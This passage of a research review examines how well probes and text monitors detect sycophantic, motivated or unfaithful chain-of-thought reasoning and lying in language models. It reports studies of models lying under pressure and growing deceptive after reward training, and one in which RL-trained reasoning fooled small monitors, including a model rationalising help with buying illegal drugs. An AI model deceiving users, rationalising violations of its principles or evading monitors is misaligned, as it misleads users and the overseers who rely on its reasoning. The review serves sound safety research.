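- Causal tests: change what the probe detects and see whether the model stops following the hint.

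Mirtaheri and Belkin report none of these controls for their probes, and they list transfer to other settings and the causal role of the probes' features as open questions. They could already make the within-question comparison with their data, because the same hard question can produce both aligned and motivated responses. Other researchers have run versions of these controls on different models and data.

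### Stronger monitors

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compared probes on Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, a far more capable monitor than GPT-5-nano. In one task, the prompt included a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. At first the hinted answer could be wrong, and monitors reached an AUC above 0.96, often just by checking whether Qwen had answered correctly. The researchers therefore made the hinted answer always correct.

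Most of Mirtaheri and Belkin's hints also named wrong options, so their monitor, GPT-5-nano, could have used the same shortcut of flagging wrong answers. It may have done worse than the probe partly because it was less able to solve the questions. A stronger monitor might have matched the probe, but by finding errors rather than by recognising rationalisation.

Ivanova and colleagues ran Qwen on each question 50 times with the hint and 50 times without. They labelled responses by how much the hint changed the answers across these runs, which is more reliable than comparing two single answers. They score a detector by multiplying the share of influenced responses it flags by the share of uninfluenced responses it does not flag, with an adjustment for answers that would have matched the hint anyway. Guessing scores 0.25.

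| Detector | Questions like those in training | Physical commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Classifier using word frequencies | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The monitor did better on familiar questions, and the probe did better on unfamiliar ones. But the unfamiliar set had only 20 questions, so the reversal could depend on which questions it happened to include.

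In another task, a user gave an opinion about who was in the wrong in a Reddit post. A linear probe scored 0.809 and GPT-5.2 with a few examples scored 0.825, so the probe had no advantage. When the task changed to judging whether comments were sarcastic, probes and monitors fell to about chance. Their AUCs fell less, which suggests that the detectors still ranked responses somewhat correctly but that the cut-off scores chosen on the first task no longer worked. Using such a detector requires a cut-off, so this is a practical failure even if some of the signal survives.

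Ferreira and colleagues addressed the difference in training more directly by fine-tuning a text monitor on labelled examples of a model relying on hints, as they did for the probe. The hints always gave the correct answer, so neither detector could succeed by spotting mistakes. The table shows AUC values for a model that reasoned in ordinary text and includes the untrained monitor, Qwen3-14B, for comparison.

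| Detector | Maths, familiar set | Maths, new set | Commonsense, familiar set | Commonsense, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained monitor | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned monitor | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Probe on the answer's activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

On maths, reading the text worked about as well as probing. The written steps contradicted the final answer in 79% of responses that relied on the hint, compared with 4% of the others, so a monitor could easily spot the mismatch. On commonsense questions, the model could more easily find plausible support for the hinted answer. The answer was missing from the reasoning in 26% of the hint-reliant responses and 7% of the others. When Ferreira and colleagues created a mismatch by swapping in reasoning from another question, the fine-tuned monitor's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

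The commonsense results are the best evidence here that activations can contain information about a hint's influence that a reader of the text misses, because the text monitor had training comparable to the probe's. But they come from one 1-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained to exploit hints, and models that learn to do this in ordinary training may encode it differently. In one of the models in Duszenko's study, text classifiers beat probes by 8.7%.

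Whether a text monitor succeeds also depends on how the influence enters the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) nudged seven frontier models with either a casual aside or an instruction to follow the nudge and conceal it. With the instruction, a monitor detected 60 to 94% of the changes in behaviour, because models repeated the instruction in their reasoning despite being told to hide it. Expert hints are closer to the casual aside, since they contain no instruction to conceal anything. High detection rates under explicit instructions are therefore weak evidence that a monitor would catch rationalised answers to ordinary users.

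### Difficulty and random labels

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) measured how much of a probe's success came from the question alone. They took maths problems that a model had answered wrongly and added a hint towards the correct answer. They kept responses that switched to this answer without mentioning the hint, and compared them with correct responses to problems the model had solved unaided. All the answers were correct, so a probe couldn't separate the two groups by detecting errors.

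| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the full response | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| Probe on the question only | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Trained text classifier | 0.611 | 0.751 |
| Surface features of the text | 0.626 | 0.703 |

The values are AUCs. The probe never matched its real score in 1,000 rounds with shuffled labels, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Much of the score could be obtained from the question or the text, but the probe still beat the best alternative by about 0.11 for Llama and 0.08 for Qwen. This suggests that difficulty explains part of such results, but probably not all.

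The labels are uncertain because the hint may not have caused many of the recorded switches. When Angdembay and colleagues asked the failed problems again without a hint, the model solved 59% of them. They also removed the hint before feeding each response back through the model to record its activations. This prevented the probe from simply detecting the hint, but it meant that their probe, unlike Mirtaheri and Belkin's, did not use the activations from when the model originally answered.

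A further test makes difficulty a less likely explanation. Angdembay and colleagues took the probe trained on hints and tested it on wrong answers from a separate benchmark, where human annotators had judged whether the reasoning was faithful. The benchmark and the training problems both drew partly on AQuA, so the questions were not entirely of a new kind. For Llama, the probe's AUC averaged 0.616 across layers, compared with 0.413 for a probe trained only on the questions. The signal was modest, but it carried over to unfaithful reasoning that researchers had not induced with a hint. For Qwen, the probe trained on hints in maths questions did not transfer, but one trained on hints in logic questions did.

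Angdembay and colleagues also trained probes on explanations that models wrote when instructed to justify a given answer. The probes easily detected these explanations but did not transfer to the human-annotated responses in either model. A high score on deliberately produced rationalisations is therefore poor evidence that a probe will detect those that arise without instruction.

In the same study, using a GPT-4o-mini judge and the probe together on Llama's wrong answers modestly improved on the judge alone. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.05. The test covered 144 responses from one model, so the gain needs confirmation on larger sets.

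For user opinions, Ivanova and colleagues found the strongest sign of a confound. They forced Qwen to answer after each sentence of its reasoning and measured the entropy of the answer probabilities, which is high when the model is undecided. A detector that used only this entropy reached an AUC of 0.83 on the user-preference task, competitive with their best methods. The model may have been unsure from the start, so that the user's opinion determined its answer without any distinctive process of rationalisation.

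*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) controlled for ability by testing each model only on questions it could answer correctly without a hint. This roughly halved how often Gemini 2.5 Flash followed hints that required a calculation. The remaining questions can still differ in how confident the model is, since a model can be correct but unsure.

### Unseen hints and causal tests

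If different cues work through the same parts of a network, a probe trained on one cue could plausibly detect others. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used activation patching to test whether they do. They used four cues towards a wrong answer: a user's suggestion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and a worked example with the wrong label. For each model, they chose the eight attention heads that reversed the most switches to the wrong answer when patched individually. They then replaced the outputs of all eight together with those from the run without the cue.

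Intervening on the chosen heads restored the correct answer in 69 to 92% of test cases in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight heads. In two models, intervening on heads chosen without using one type of cue still reversed 60 to 98% of the switches when tested on that type.

This is strong causal evidence that the cues share much of their mechanism, at least when models choose a letter without writing any reasoning. The same heads contributed only modestly to sycophancy on free-form answers, and in Qwen-2.5-14B the effect was spread over more heads. Gupta and colleagues did not test probes, so their result makes it plausible, but does not show, that Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes would transfer between hints.

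In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) causally tested probes that read activations before the reasoning. They gave five small models yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a statement about sport was plausible. Their probe was the difference between the average activations before "yes" answers and before "no" answers. It predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning often helped the models most.

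They then added multiples of this difference to the activations while the model wrote. In every comparison, this flipped more answers than adding a random vector of the same length at right angles to the difference. The random vectors also flipped many answers, often approaching the 50% rate that guessing would produce. In some cases, the model invented support for its new answer, once claiming that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player. In others, the facts it stated were correct but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

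The experiment shows that a direction found in the model's activations before it reasons can influence its answer. But Cox and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may have come from changing the answer directly. Steering had little effect in the one reasoning model they tested. Their probe predicted which answer a model would give, whereas Mirtaheri and Belkin's predicted whether the answer depended on a hint.

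A closer causal test would intervene on the activations that Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes use. This is possible because the main directions of the RFM's final matrix M can serve as steering vectors, as in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. If removing those directions made a model return to its unhinted answers, while removing equally large random directions did not, the probe would be detecting something that helps the hint change the answer. If the answers stayed the same, the probe might be detecting only difficulty or disagreement, or the model might also carry the hint's influence in other directions.

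## Comparing a model's claims with its own estimate of the truth

A detector may show that a user's opinion changed a model's answer, but the opinion may also have changed the model's judgment. To test whether a model answered against its own judgment, researchers compare its claim with an estimate of what it judges to be true. They make this estimate in three main ways, which can give different results for the same model.

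### Three ways to estimate what a model holds true

The simplest way to get a model's own estimate of the truth is to ask it in a fresh conversation, without pressure. This method can be used on any model, including commercial ones, but it assumes that the model answers neutral questions candidly. A single answer may also be a guess, so careful researchers ask several times.

A second way is to list the possible answers and read the probability the model gives to each answer's letter. This gives a degree of confidence instead of a single answer. The order of the options can affect the result, so researchers may change which letter each answer gets and average its probabilities. If the answer "Jupiter" gets 70% as option A and 50% as option B, the estimate from those two layouts is 60%.

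The third way is to use a truth probe, which researchers fit so that known true statements score higher than false ones. They can then use it to score a new statement, such as "Saturn has the shortest day". Because the researchers choose the facts behind the labels, the probe may learn some other difference between the true and false statements. For example, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) argues that a probe fitted only where the model should answer truthfully cannot distinguish the truth from the answer the task calls for.

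The first two methods use the model's output, while the probe reads its activations. The probe can also score the pressured response itself, whereas a neutral question shows only what the model would say without pressure.

### Neutral questions and statements under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, used neutral questions to separate honesty from accuracy. Their benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has four steps:

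1. Give the model a pressure prompt, in which a false statement would serve some goal, and record its statement, S.
2. Ask about the same proposition neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions, ask two related questions as well.
3. Use a language model judge to convert each response into a value for the proposition, such as "above 5%".
4. If the neutral answers are consistent, treat them as the model's belief, B, and compare B with S.

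The model counts as lying if S differs from B, and as inaccurate if B differs from the truth, so it can be honest but inaccurate. It does not count as lying if it evades the question or its neutral answers conflict.

Among ten well-known models from 2024 and early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The lower honesty may be partly because larger models gave consistent answers to neutral prompts more often, so more of their statements could count as lies.

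The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model that refused every pressure prompt would score 100%. The share of explicitly honest responses is therefore also informative. It was at most 46% for every model whose breakdown Ren and colleagues show.

To check the benchmark, they labelled 150 examples by hand, and the final verdicts agreed with the automated ones in 86.4% of cases. They also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier statement had been true, and its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time. This second check is weaker than the agreement rate suggests, because GPT-4o could recognise a statement as false when rereading it even if it had not represented the statement as false when writing it.

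Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claim new evidence, because these might change the model's belief. This makes the neutral answer a better estimate of what the model believes under pressure. It also makes the benchmark less useful for studying sycophancy, since an expert's opinion is the kind of evidence the rule excludes. The method also does not cover one of the benchmark's six scenario types. According to a table in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), this type has no neutral questions because the prompt itself gives the model the facts. A lie in this type contradicts the prompt rather than something the model learned in training.

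### When a falsehood is a lie

The same problem affects tests of lie detectors. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe that it is blue, but it may instead have come to believe the false claim or have learned the reply as a reflex. They reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal something, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. If a detector fails on such a model, the reason may be that the model was not lying.

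The team therefore trained 13 models that revealed the hidden belief in their written reasoning. One model's reasoning stated that the user was female, and the model chose feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. When the user asked directly, the reasoning again stated that the user was female, but the model replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

Three detectors that used activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 (guessing gives 0.5) on lies induced by a prompt. Two earlier detectors, one of them an activation probe, fell to 0.52 and 0.50 on the trained models. A new probe trained on activations from a follow-up question about lying reached 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, but the team had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief, which favoured this detector.

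Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in their tests. Researchers can establish that a model believes the opposite of what it says only if they have already detected the lie in some setting. The tests can therefore include only lies that some method can expose, and a detector's score on them may poorly predict how well it detects lies that no current method exposes.

In an influential 2025 paper, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues corrected how the released code set the probe's cut-off and found that the probe caught 73.2%.

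### Whether truth probes detect sycophantic falsehoods

If a model changes its answer to agree with a user but still represents its original answer as true, a general truth probe should score the new answer as false. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. They trained linear probes on five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgments. Probes trained on one kind generally worked well on the others.

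For the sycophancy test, the researchers first recorded the model's answers to science and maths questions. They then added a biography in which the user claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and stated an answer. They counted a response as a sycophantic lie when the model switched to the user's answer. For comparison, they used a response in which the model kept its original answer when given the same question and biography but a different user opinion.

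The truth probes barely distinguished the two kinds of response, with an AUC of about 0.55. Probes from earlier work, including 2025 work on deception, also failed. Probes transferred better in base models, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants. A probe trained on four of the statement types reached 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama's 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions.

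Ying and colleagues interpret this as a change in how chat models represent sycophantic lies. But the result could also occur if the user had persuaded the model. Suppose the model first answered "Jupiter", then read that an astronomer believes the answer is Saturn, and came to consider Saturn more likely. A perfect truth probe would score "Saturn" as true in this response and "Jupiter" as true in the comparison response. Its AUC would then be 0.5, even though it missed no lies. We therefore can't tell from the low AUC whether the probe failed or the model's estimate changed.

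A probe trained on all the kinds of data together, including sycophancy, performed well on every kind. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has a general truth direction, which training on one kind at a time fails to find. This probe could be useful as a detector, but because its training data included labelled examples of sycophancy, it may have added a signal specific to sycophancy to an ordinary truth signal. The team raises a similar possibility, that a general direction is a sum of more specific ones.

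Their interventions suggest that the general direction has little useful effect on answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, they steered the model along different directions and measured the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log ratio by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio itself by about 5%. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07. Both effects are too small to change many answers, as the team acknowledges.

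*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* found a more effective direction for a different case, where a user challenges a correct answer. Steering along it in selected attention heads raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy after the challenge from 37.2% to 49.3%, compared with 39.0% for a random direction. In Gemma-3-4B, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 53.6%, compared with 42.7% for a random direction. The direction overlapped little with "truthful" directions from earlier research. The signals that track whether a claim is true may therefore differ from those that determine whether the model changes its answer when challenged, so a probe for one might not detect the other.

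Newer datasets are designed to keep probes from succeeding for the wrong reason. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes honest agreement with correct users in 29% of its non-sycophantic examples, so a probe that detects only agreement gets these wrong. For every model it tests, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses only facts that the smallest model judges correctly, because agreeing with a false claim may otherwise reflect ignorance. Larger models probably judge most of these facts correctly too, but this is an assumption. The study also pairs the same fixed reply with a true and a false claim, so a probe cannot infer the label from the reply's wording. But the tested model did not generate the reply, so its activations may differ from those it has when it generates agreement itself.

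### The Bullshit Index

A model can also make claims with little regard for its own estimate, without consistently saying the opposite. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called speech produced with indifference to truth "bullshit". Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, proposed an index of this indifference. For each statement, p is the probability that the model gives to the statement being true, and y is its claim, 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The index is

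BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((m₁ − m₀) / s) × √(q(1 − q))

Here m₁ is the average belief for statements the model claims are true, and m₀ is the average for those it claims are false. The standard deviation of all the beliefs is s, and q is the share of "true" claims. The correlation between beliefs and claims is r, so an index near 0 means they are closely related and an index near 1 means they are almost unrelated.

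Take four statements with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose the model claims that the first two are true and the last two false. Then m₁ is 0.85, m₀ is 0.25, s is 0.304 and q is 0.5, so

r = (0.60 / 0.304) × 0.5 ≈ 0.99, and BI ≈ 0.01

If the model also claims that the third statement is true, m₁ falls to 0.667, m₀ falls to 0.2 and q rises to 0.75:

r = (0.467 / 0.304) × 0.433 ≈ 0.66, and BI ≈ 0.34

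The table adds two other cases with the same beliefs.

| Claims, in order of belief | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| True, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| True, true, true, false | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| False, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| True, true, true, true | Undefined | Undefined |

A model that always claims the opposite of what it holds to be true has the same low index as an honest one. Liang and colleagues therefore also check the sign of r, which is negative when a model lies systematically. If a model claims that everything is true, which may be the clearest case of indifference, the index is undefined because there are no "false" claims from which to compute m₀.

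The second row shows that a higher index can also mean that a model overclaims, even if its beliefs still determine which claims it makes. The model says "true" for the three statements it rates most likely and "false" for the least likely one, so its claims follow the order of its beliefs perfectly. It has only lowered its threshold for saying "true" to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3.

### Training for user satisfaction

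Liang and colleagues used the index to study reward pressure in a simulated shop. A customer asks an assistant which of three products has a certain feature. The customer can see only the prices, while the assistant also has a list of product details. The researchers used 3,600 scenarios, in which the list showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or left this information out. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

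The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant's list said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way. Its positive claims rose from 22.3% to 79.1% when the list had no information and from 18.8% to 70.9% when the product lacked the feature.

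The third row of the table is the strongest evidence that the model's claims contradicted information it had, because the prompt stated that the feature was missing. When the prompt did not say whether the feature was present, a positive claim was unsupported but may not have contradicted the model's own estimate of the truth. In one such example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the model correctly named the two products that had one. After training, it recommended a cheaper product whose filter type was not specified, saying that it "may meet your requirement".

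The index rose from 0.379 before training to 0.665 after it. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the truth, not confused about it. They estimated its belief by asking it a multiple-choice question about whether the product had the feature, with "yes" and "no" as the only options, and using the probability of the first token of the reply. The estimate is therefore another output of the same trained model, and training could have changed how the model answers this question too. The experiment did not examine activations. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

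The belief question also had no "unknown" option, although the question used to classify the assistant's claims did. A model with no information had to divide its probability between "yes" and "no", so the result may be a poor measure of what it believed. The increase in false claims is stronger evidence than the change in the index, because it comes from comparing the model's claims directly with the list.

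A reply can mislead without raising the index if each of its claims matches the model's belief. This can happen in paltering, which is the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became 57.8% more frequent after training, as rated by a language model judge. But when 10 people independently judged each reply in a separate set of scenarios, they agreed only slightly about which replies contained paltering. Paltering may have increased considerably, but its frequency is harder to measure than that of false claims.

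### Training on answers a model disbelieves

In the shop, training rewarded satisfying claims, and false claims became more common. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, instead fine-tuned models directly on false answers and measured the effects on unrelated behaviour. They mainly used Qwen3.6-27B and questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports.

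The researchers first instructed the model to write wrong answers, then had it rewrite them three times to be more wrong. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer's wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers divided the answers into five groups. In one example, the mildest wrong answer placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, a middle one placed it in London, and the most extreme had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group and compared each copy with one trained on correct answers.

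They then asked questions unrelated to the training data and had a language model judge whether the answers were misaligned (for example, harmful). When the training data was mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% with the mildest errors to more than 60% with the most extreme. General knowledge and other abilities changed little, so damage to the model is unlikely to explain the rise.

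The original model's estimate predicted this effect. The team listed the true answer with one wrong answer from each group and measured the probability the original model gave to each. Trained copies became more misaligned when the original model had given less probability to the kind of wrong answer in their training data. Within each domain, the correlation was stronger than 0.8 on one set of test questions and 0.7 on another.

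### Why the estimates disagree

After fine-tuning, the three ways of estimating what the model held true no longer agreed.

| Estimate | What the model has to do | Result after training on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | Write an answer to the question | A wrong answer, about as wrong as the training data |
| Multiple-choice probabilities | Choose among six answers shown together | A preference for the true answer |
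| Truth probe | Process one proposed answer, whose activations the probe then scores | Less difference between true answers and the kind of wrong answer used in training |

Wrong answers also became harder for the probe to distinguish from true ones as the training data became more wrong. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call the disagreement "internal inconsistency". They suggest that it causes the misalignment, but did not isolate the cause of the inconsistency.

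The differences between the tasks may explain much of it. Fine-tuning used questions with written answers, so it directly changed what the model writes in that format. It did not train the model to choose among lettered options, and a model may still recognise the true answer in a list even if it would no longer write it. Recognition should be especially easy when some alternatives are implausible, such as a tower floating in the sea. The probe, however, scores each answer separately. Its scores may have changed because the model's estimate changed, or because fine-tuning altered how the activations relate to the probe. The latter can also happen after reinforcement learning.

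These results make it hard to attribute a single hidden belief to the model. Suppose a trained copy consistently says that the Eiffel Tower is in London. If we took its answer to a simple neutral question as its belief, that belief would be London and would match its claim. But its multiple-choice probabilities would favour Paris, suggesting that it is stating a falsehood against its own estimate. Whether the model "knows" the tower is in Paris would therefore depend on the measure.

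Researchers could treat one of the measurements as the model's real belief, but they would have to show that it predicts the model's behaviour in other settings better than the other measurements do. Alternatively, they could follow Ren and colleagues, who describe a belief as a fact that a model uses consistently. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should say so, and should also give directions to Paris when asked how to drive to the capital. By this standard, a model whose estimates conflict has no settled belief on the question. This seems to describe the fine-tuned models better, and we can still speak of belief in the many ordinary cases where the estimates agree.

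### One false fact in two versions

In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed one fact at a time, using 12 facts that the original model held true according to a truth probe. For each fact, they created two sets of training answers that asserted the same falsehood. For example, one fact was that the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union in 2016, and both sets of answers said that Remain had won.

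For the instructed version, a system prompt told the model to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, based on the false claim, and never to acknowledge that the claim was false. For the immersive version, the prompt described a world in which Remain had won, along with the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. The researchers removed these prompts before fine-tuning, so the copies were trained only on the questions and answers. Any difference between the copies therefore had to come from the answers.

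The team then used the truth probe to measure how much of the original belief survived:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. If true statements about the referendum average 1.2, false ones average 0.4 and s is 0.5, the surviving belief is 1.6. A negative value means the probe scores the false version higher.

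Among copies trained on the instructed version, those with more surviving belief in the true fact gave more misaligned answers. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions, excluding an exception about Pluto. Most copies trained on the immersive version had negative values for surviving belief. The instructed copies were more misaligned than the immersive copies for all 12 facts on one question set and for 11 on the other, with a tie on the twelfth.

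Ordinary checks of the training data would not have revealed this difference. Two content filters flagged at most about 2% of the answers in any of the false datasets they screened, compared with at least 75% in datasets of bad medical or financial advice. Testing whether a trained copy states the new fact would not help either, because both versions teach it to do so.

### Correlation and cause

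The experiments provide good causal evidence about training data. The researchers chose how wrong the training answers were and kept the model and type of question the same, so the more extreme training answers very likely caused the higher rate of misaligned answers. Similarly, the two versions of each false fact had different effects even though they asserted the same thing.

The evidence that disbelief caused the misalignment is weaker, because the researchers did not vary disbelief independently of the training data. Answers that a model finds less believable are also more absurd, so training on them may teach it to act as a character who confidently says false things, regardless of what it believes. The study offers some support for this alternative, because within each domain, activations associated with dishonesty and overconfidence were stronger for the more extreme training data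 even before fine-tuning.

The instructed and immersive answers also differed in wording, and a simple classifier that counted words could tell them apart 89.3% of the time. Among copies with the same surviving belief, those trained on the immersive answers tended to be less misaligned. Surviving belief may therefore be part of the cause, but it can't be all of it.

The two experiments also gave opposite results for the truth probe. With the graded wrong answers, misalignment was highest where the probe distinguished least between true answers and the trained falsehoods, but with single facts it was highest where the probe still clearly favoured the truth. So the inconsistency that supposedly causes misalignment is mainly between the written answer and the multiple-choice probabilities in the first experiment, and between the written answer and the probe in the second. The two cases may have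 a common cause, but these measurements do not identify it.

A more direct test would keep the false answers the same and vary only how much the model accepts them. Researchers could first teach some copies of the model the false claim by another method, confirm with all three estimates that they had accepted it, and then fine-tune every copy on the same answers. If these copies became less misaligned than the others, disbelief would be a much more plausible cause of the misalignment.

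## How rewarded conclusions shape written reasoning

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models directly on false answers. A checker that scores only the final answer affects the reasoning before it less directly, since any reasoning that ends in a rewarded answer earns the same score. That reasoning may be a poor argument, which a reader can recognise from the text alone. It may also be unfaithful, which researchers can establish only by comparing the text with other evidence, such as the model's activations or its answers to altered prompts.

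### Rewarded choices against written principles

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to give one kind of answer, then gave it written principles that demanded the opposite. They did this in five settings:

| Questions | Training rewarded | Principles demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Complying | Avoiding harm |
| A certain outcome or a gamble | The certain outcome | The gamble |
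| A certain outcome or a gamble | The gamble | The certain outcome |
| A reward now or a larger one later | The later reward | The immediate reward |
| A reward now or a larger one later | The immediate reward | The later reward |

Each question set had about 300 examples, and the researchers kept about a fifth for testing. In each of ten training rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training prompt, with its reasoning and its answer in separate sections. For the choices, a response scored 1 if it recommended the rewarded option and 0 otherwise. For harmful requests, another copy of Llama 3 8B rated how fully the response complied. The researchers then used the highest-scoring response to each prompt as an example of what to write and the lowest-scoring one as an example of what to avoid. By the end, the models usually reached the maximum score.

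For testing, the researchers put the principles, which they call a constitution, in the system prompt. In all five settings, as training went on, models followed the principles less and increasingly argued in their reasoning that the rewarded choice satisfied the principles.

In the safe-against-risky setting, for example, the principles called for the option with "the most guaranteed, predictable results". A model rewarded for gambling learned to recommend the gamble anyway and to justify it under those principles. When the principles instead called for accepting calculated risks, a model rewarded for caution learned to recommend the safe option and justify it under them. Because the effect appeared in both directions, an existing preference in Llama for one option can't explain it.

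The reasoning about harmful requests changed in the same way. When asked how to buy illegal drugs without getting caught, a model trained for one round wrote that the request was harmful and that it would discuss the dangers of drug use. After four rounds, it wrote that the request did not explicitly promote harm to any individual or group, so answering would not directly violate the principle of harmlessness.

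Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, in the psychological sense of working towards a conclusion one already wants. They use the term to describe the quality of the argument, whereas Mirtaheri and Belkin apply the label "motivated" based only on whether a hint changed the answer.

The test prompt asked for some of this rationalising. In the four settings with choices, the model had to state which option it preferred and then explain how each principle supported that option. If the choice seemed to conflict with a principle, the model had to explain "how your choice actually fulfills" it. A model that followed these instructions would defend its first preference regardless of the principles. Howe and Carroll therefore also tried prompts that simply told the model to follow the principles rigorously. Models then complied more often on average, but in most settings compliance still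 fell over training and motivated reasoning still increased, though less smoothly. These results are better evidence that the training itself led to rationalising. So are the results for harmful requests, where the prompt did not ask for a preference first.

### How evaluators judged the reasoning

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Its prompt included the principles, the question, the reasoning and a description of warning signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. The average score rose steadily over training. Two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had refused to score most of the responses to harmful requests.

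To check the evaluator's scores, one researcher rated 50 responses from the eighth round of one setting. The researcher's and evaluator's scores were identical in 27 cases, differed by at most one point in 46, and were at opposite ends of the scale in one. When the researchers reduced the scores to "motivated" or "not motivated", Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.80. This is good agreement, but it comes from one rater and one setting. The evaluator could also tell from the reasoning which option the model was defending, and the share of reasoning scored as fully genuine fell closely in line with compliance. The scores may therefore partly reflect whether the model broke the principle rather than the quality of its argument.

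In a second experiment, Howe and Carroll tested whether the reasoning could mislead a monitor. They asked an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B whether each response followed the principles, once with only the final answer and once with the reasoning as well. They counted the violations that the monitor caught from the answer alone but missed when it was also given the reasoning. The count increased over training in all five settings. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, the count never exceeded 2 out of about 60. The subtitle of the paper's latest version, "RL-Induced Motivated Reasoning Fools CoT Monitors", fits the results for the small monitor but hardly those for the larger one. Howe and Carroll note that companies often use small monitors to save time and money.

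Some of the missed violations may come from a lenient standard in the monitor's prompt, not from deception. The prompt told the monitor to judge whether the model had made a "reasonable, good-faith effort" to apply the principles, not whether its choice was correct. In the prompt's worked example, an assistant chose an immediate reward although the principles favoured waiting, argued that this option had long-term value, and received a passing mark. A monitor that follows this example should accept many motivated arguments, but it has no argument to accept when it sees only the answer. With a stricter prompt, the monitor would probably catch more violations but might also wrongly flag more honest interpretations.

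One of the larger model's rare mistakes shows how close such a judgment can be. A samurai could have a fine katana now or a legendary sword in a year, and the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit. The model chose the katana because the legendary sword's value was uncertain and "I may not even need it in a year". Gemini accepted this as a reasonable interpretation, since a certain benefit now can be worth more than an uncertain one later.

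Howe and Carroll separate motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A model might reach its choice through a biased argument and write that argument down accurately, which would mislead a monitor even though the text was faithful. They did not examine activations, so their results mainly show bad arguments. A simple extension could also test faithfulness by giving the same trained model each set of principles in turn. If the model recommended the gamble both times and cited the principles it had been given as its reason, those principles could not have decided the choice.

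### A learned rule that the reasoning leaves out

*Do models say what they learn?*, a study of loan approvals, is better evidence of a mismatch because the researchers knew exactly which factor decided the answers. They describe the work as incomplete and below publication standard.

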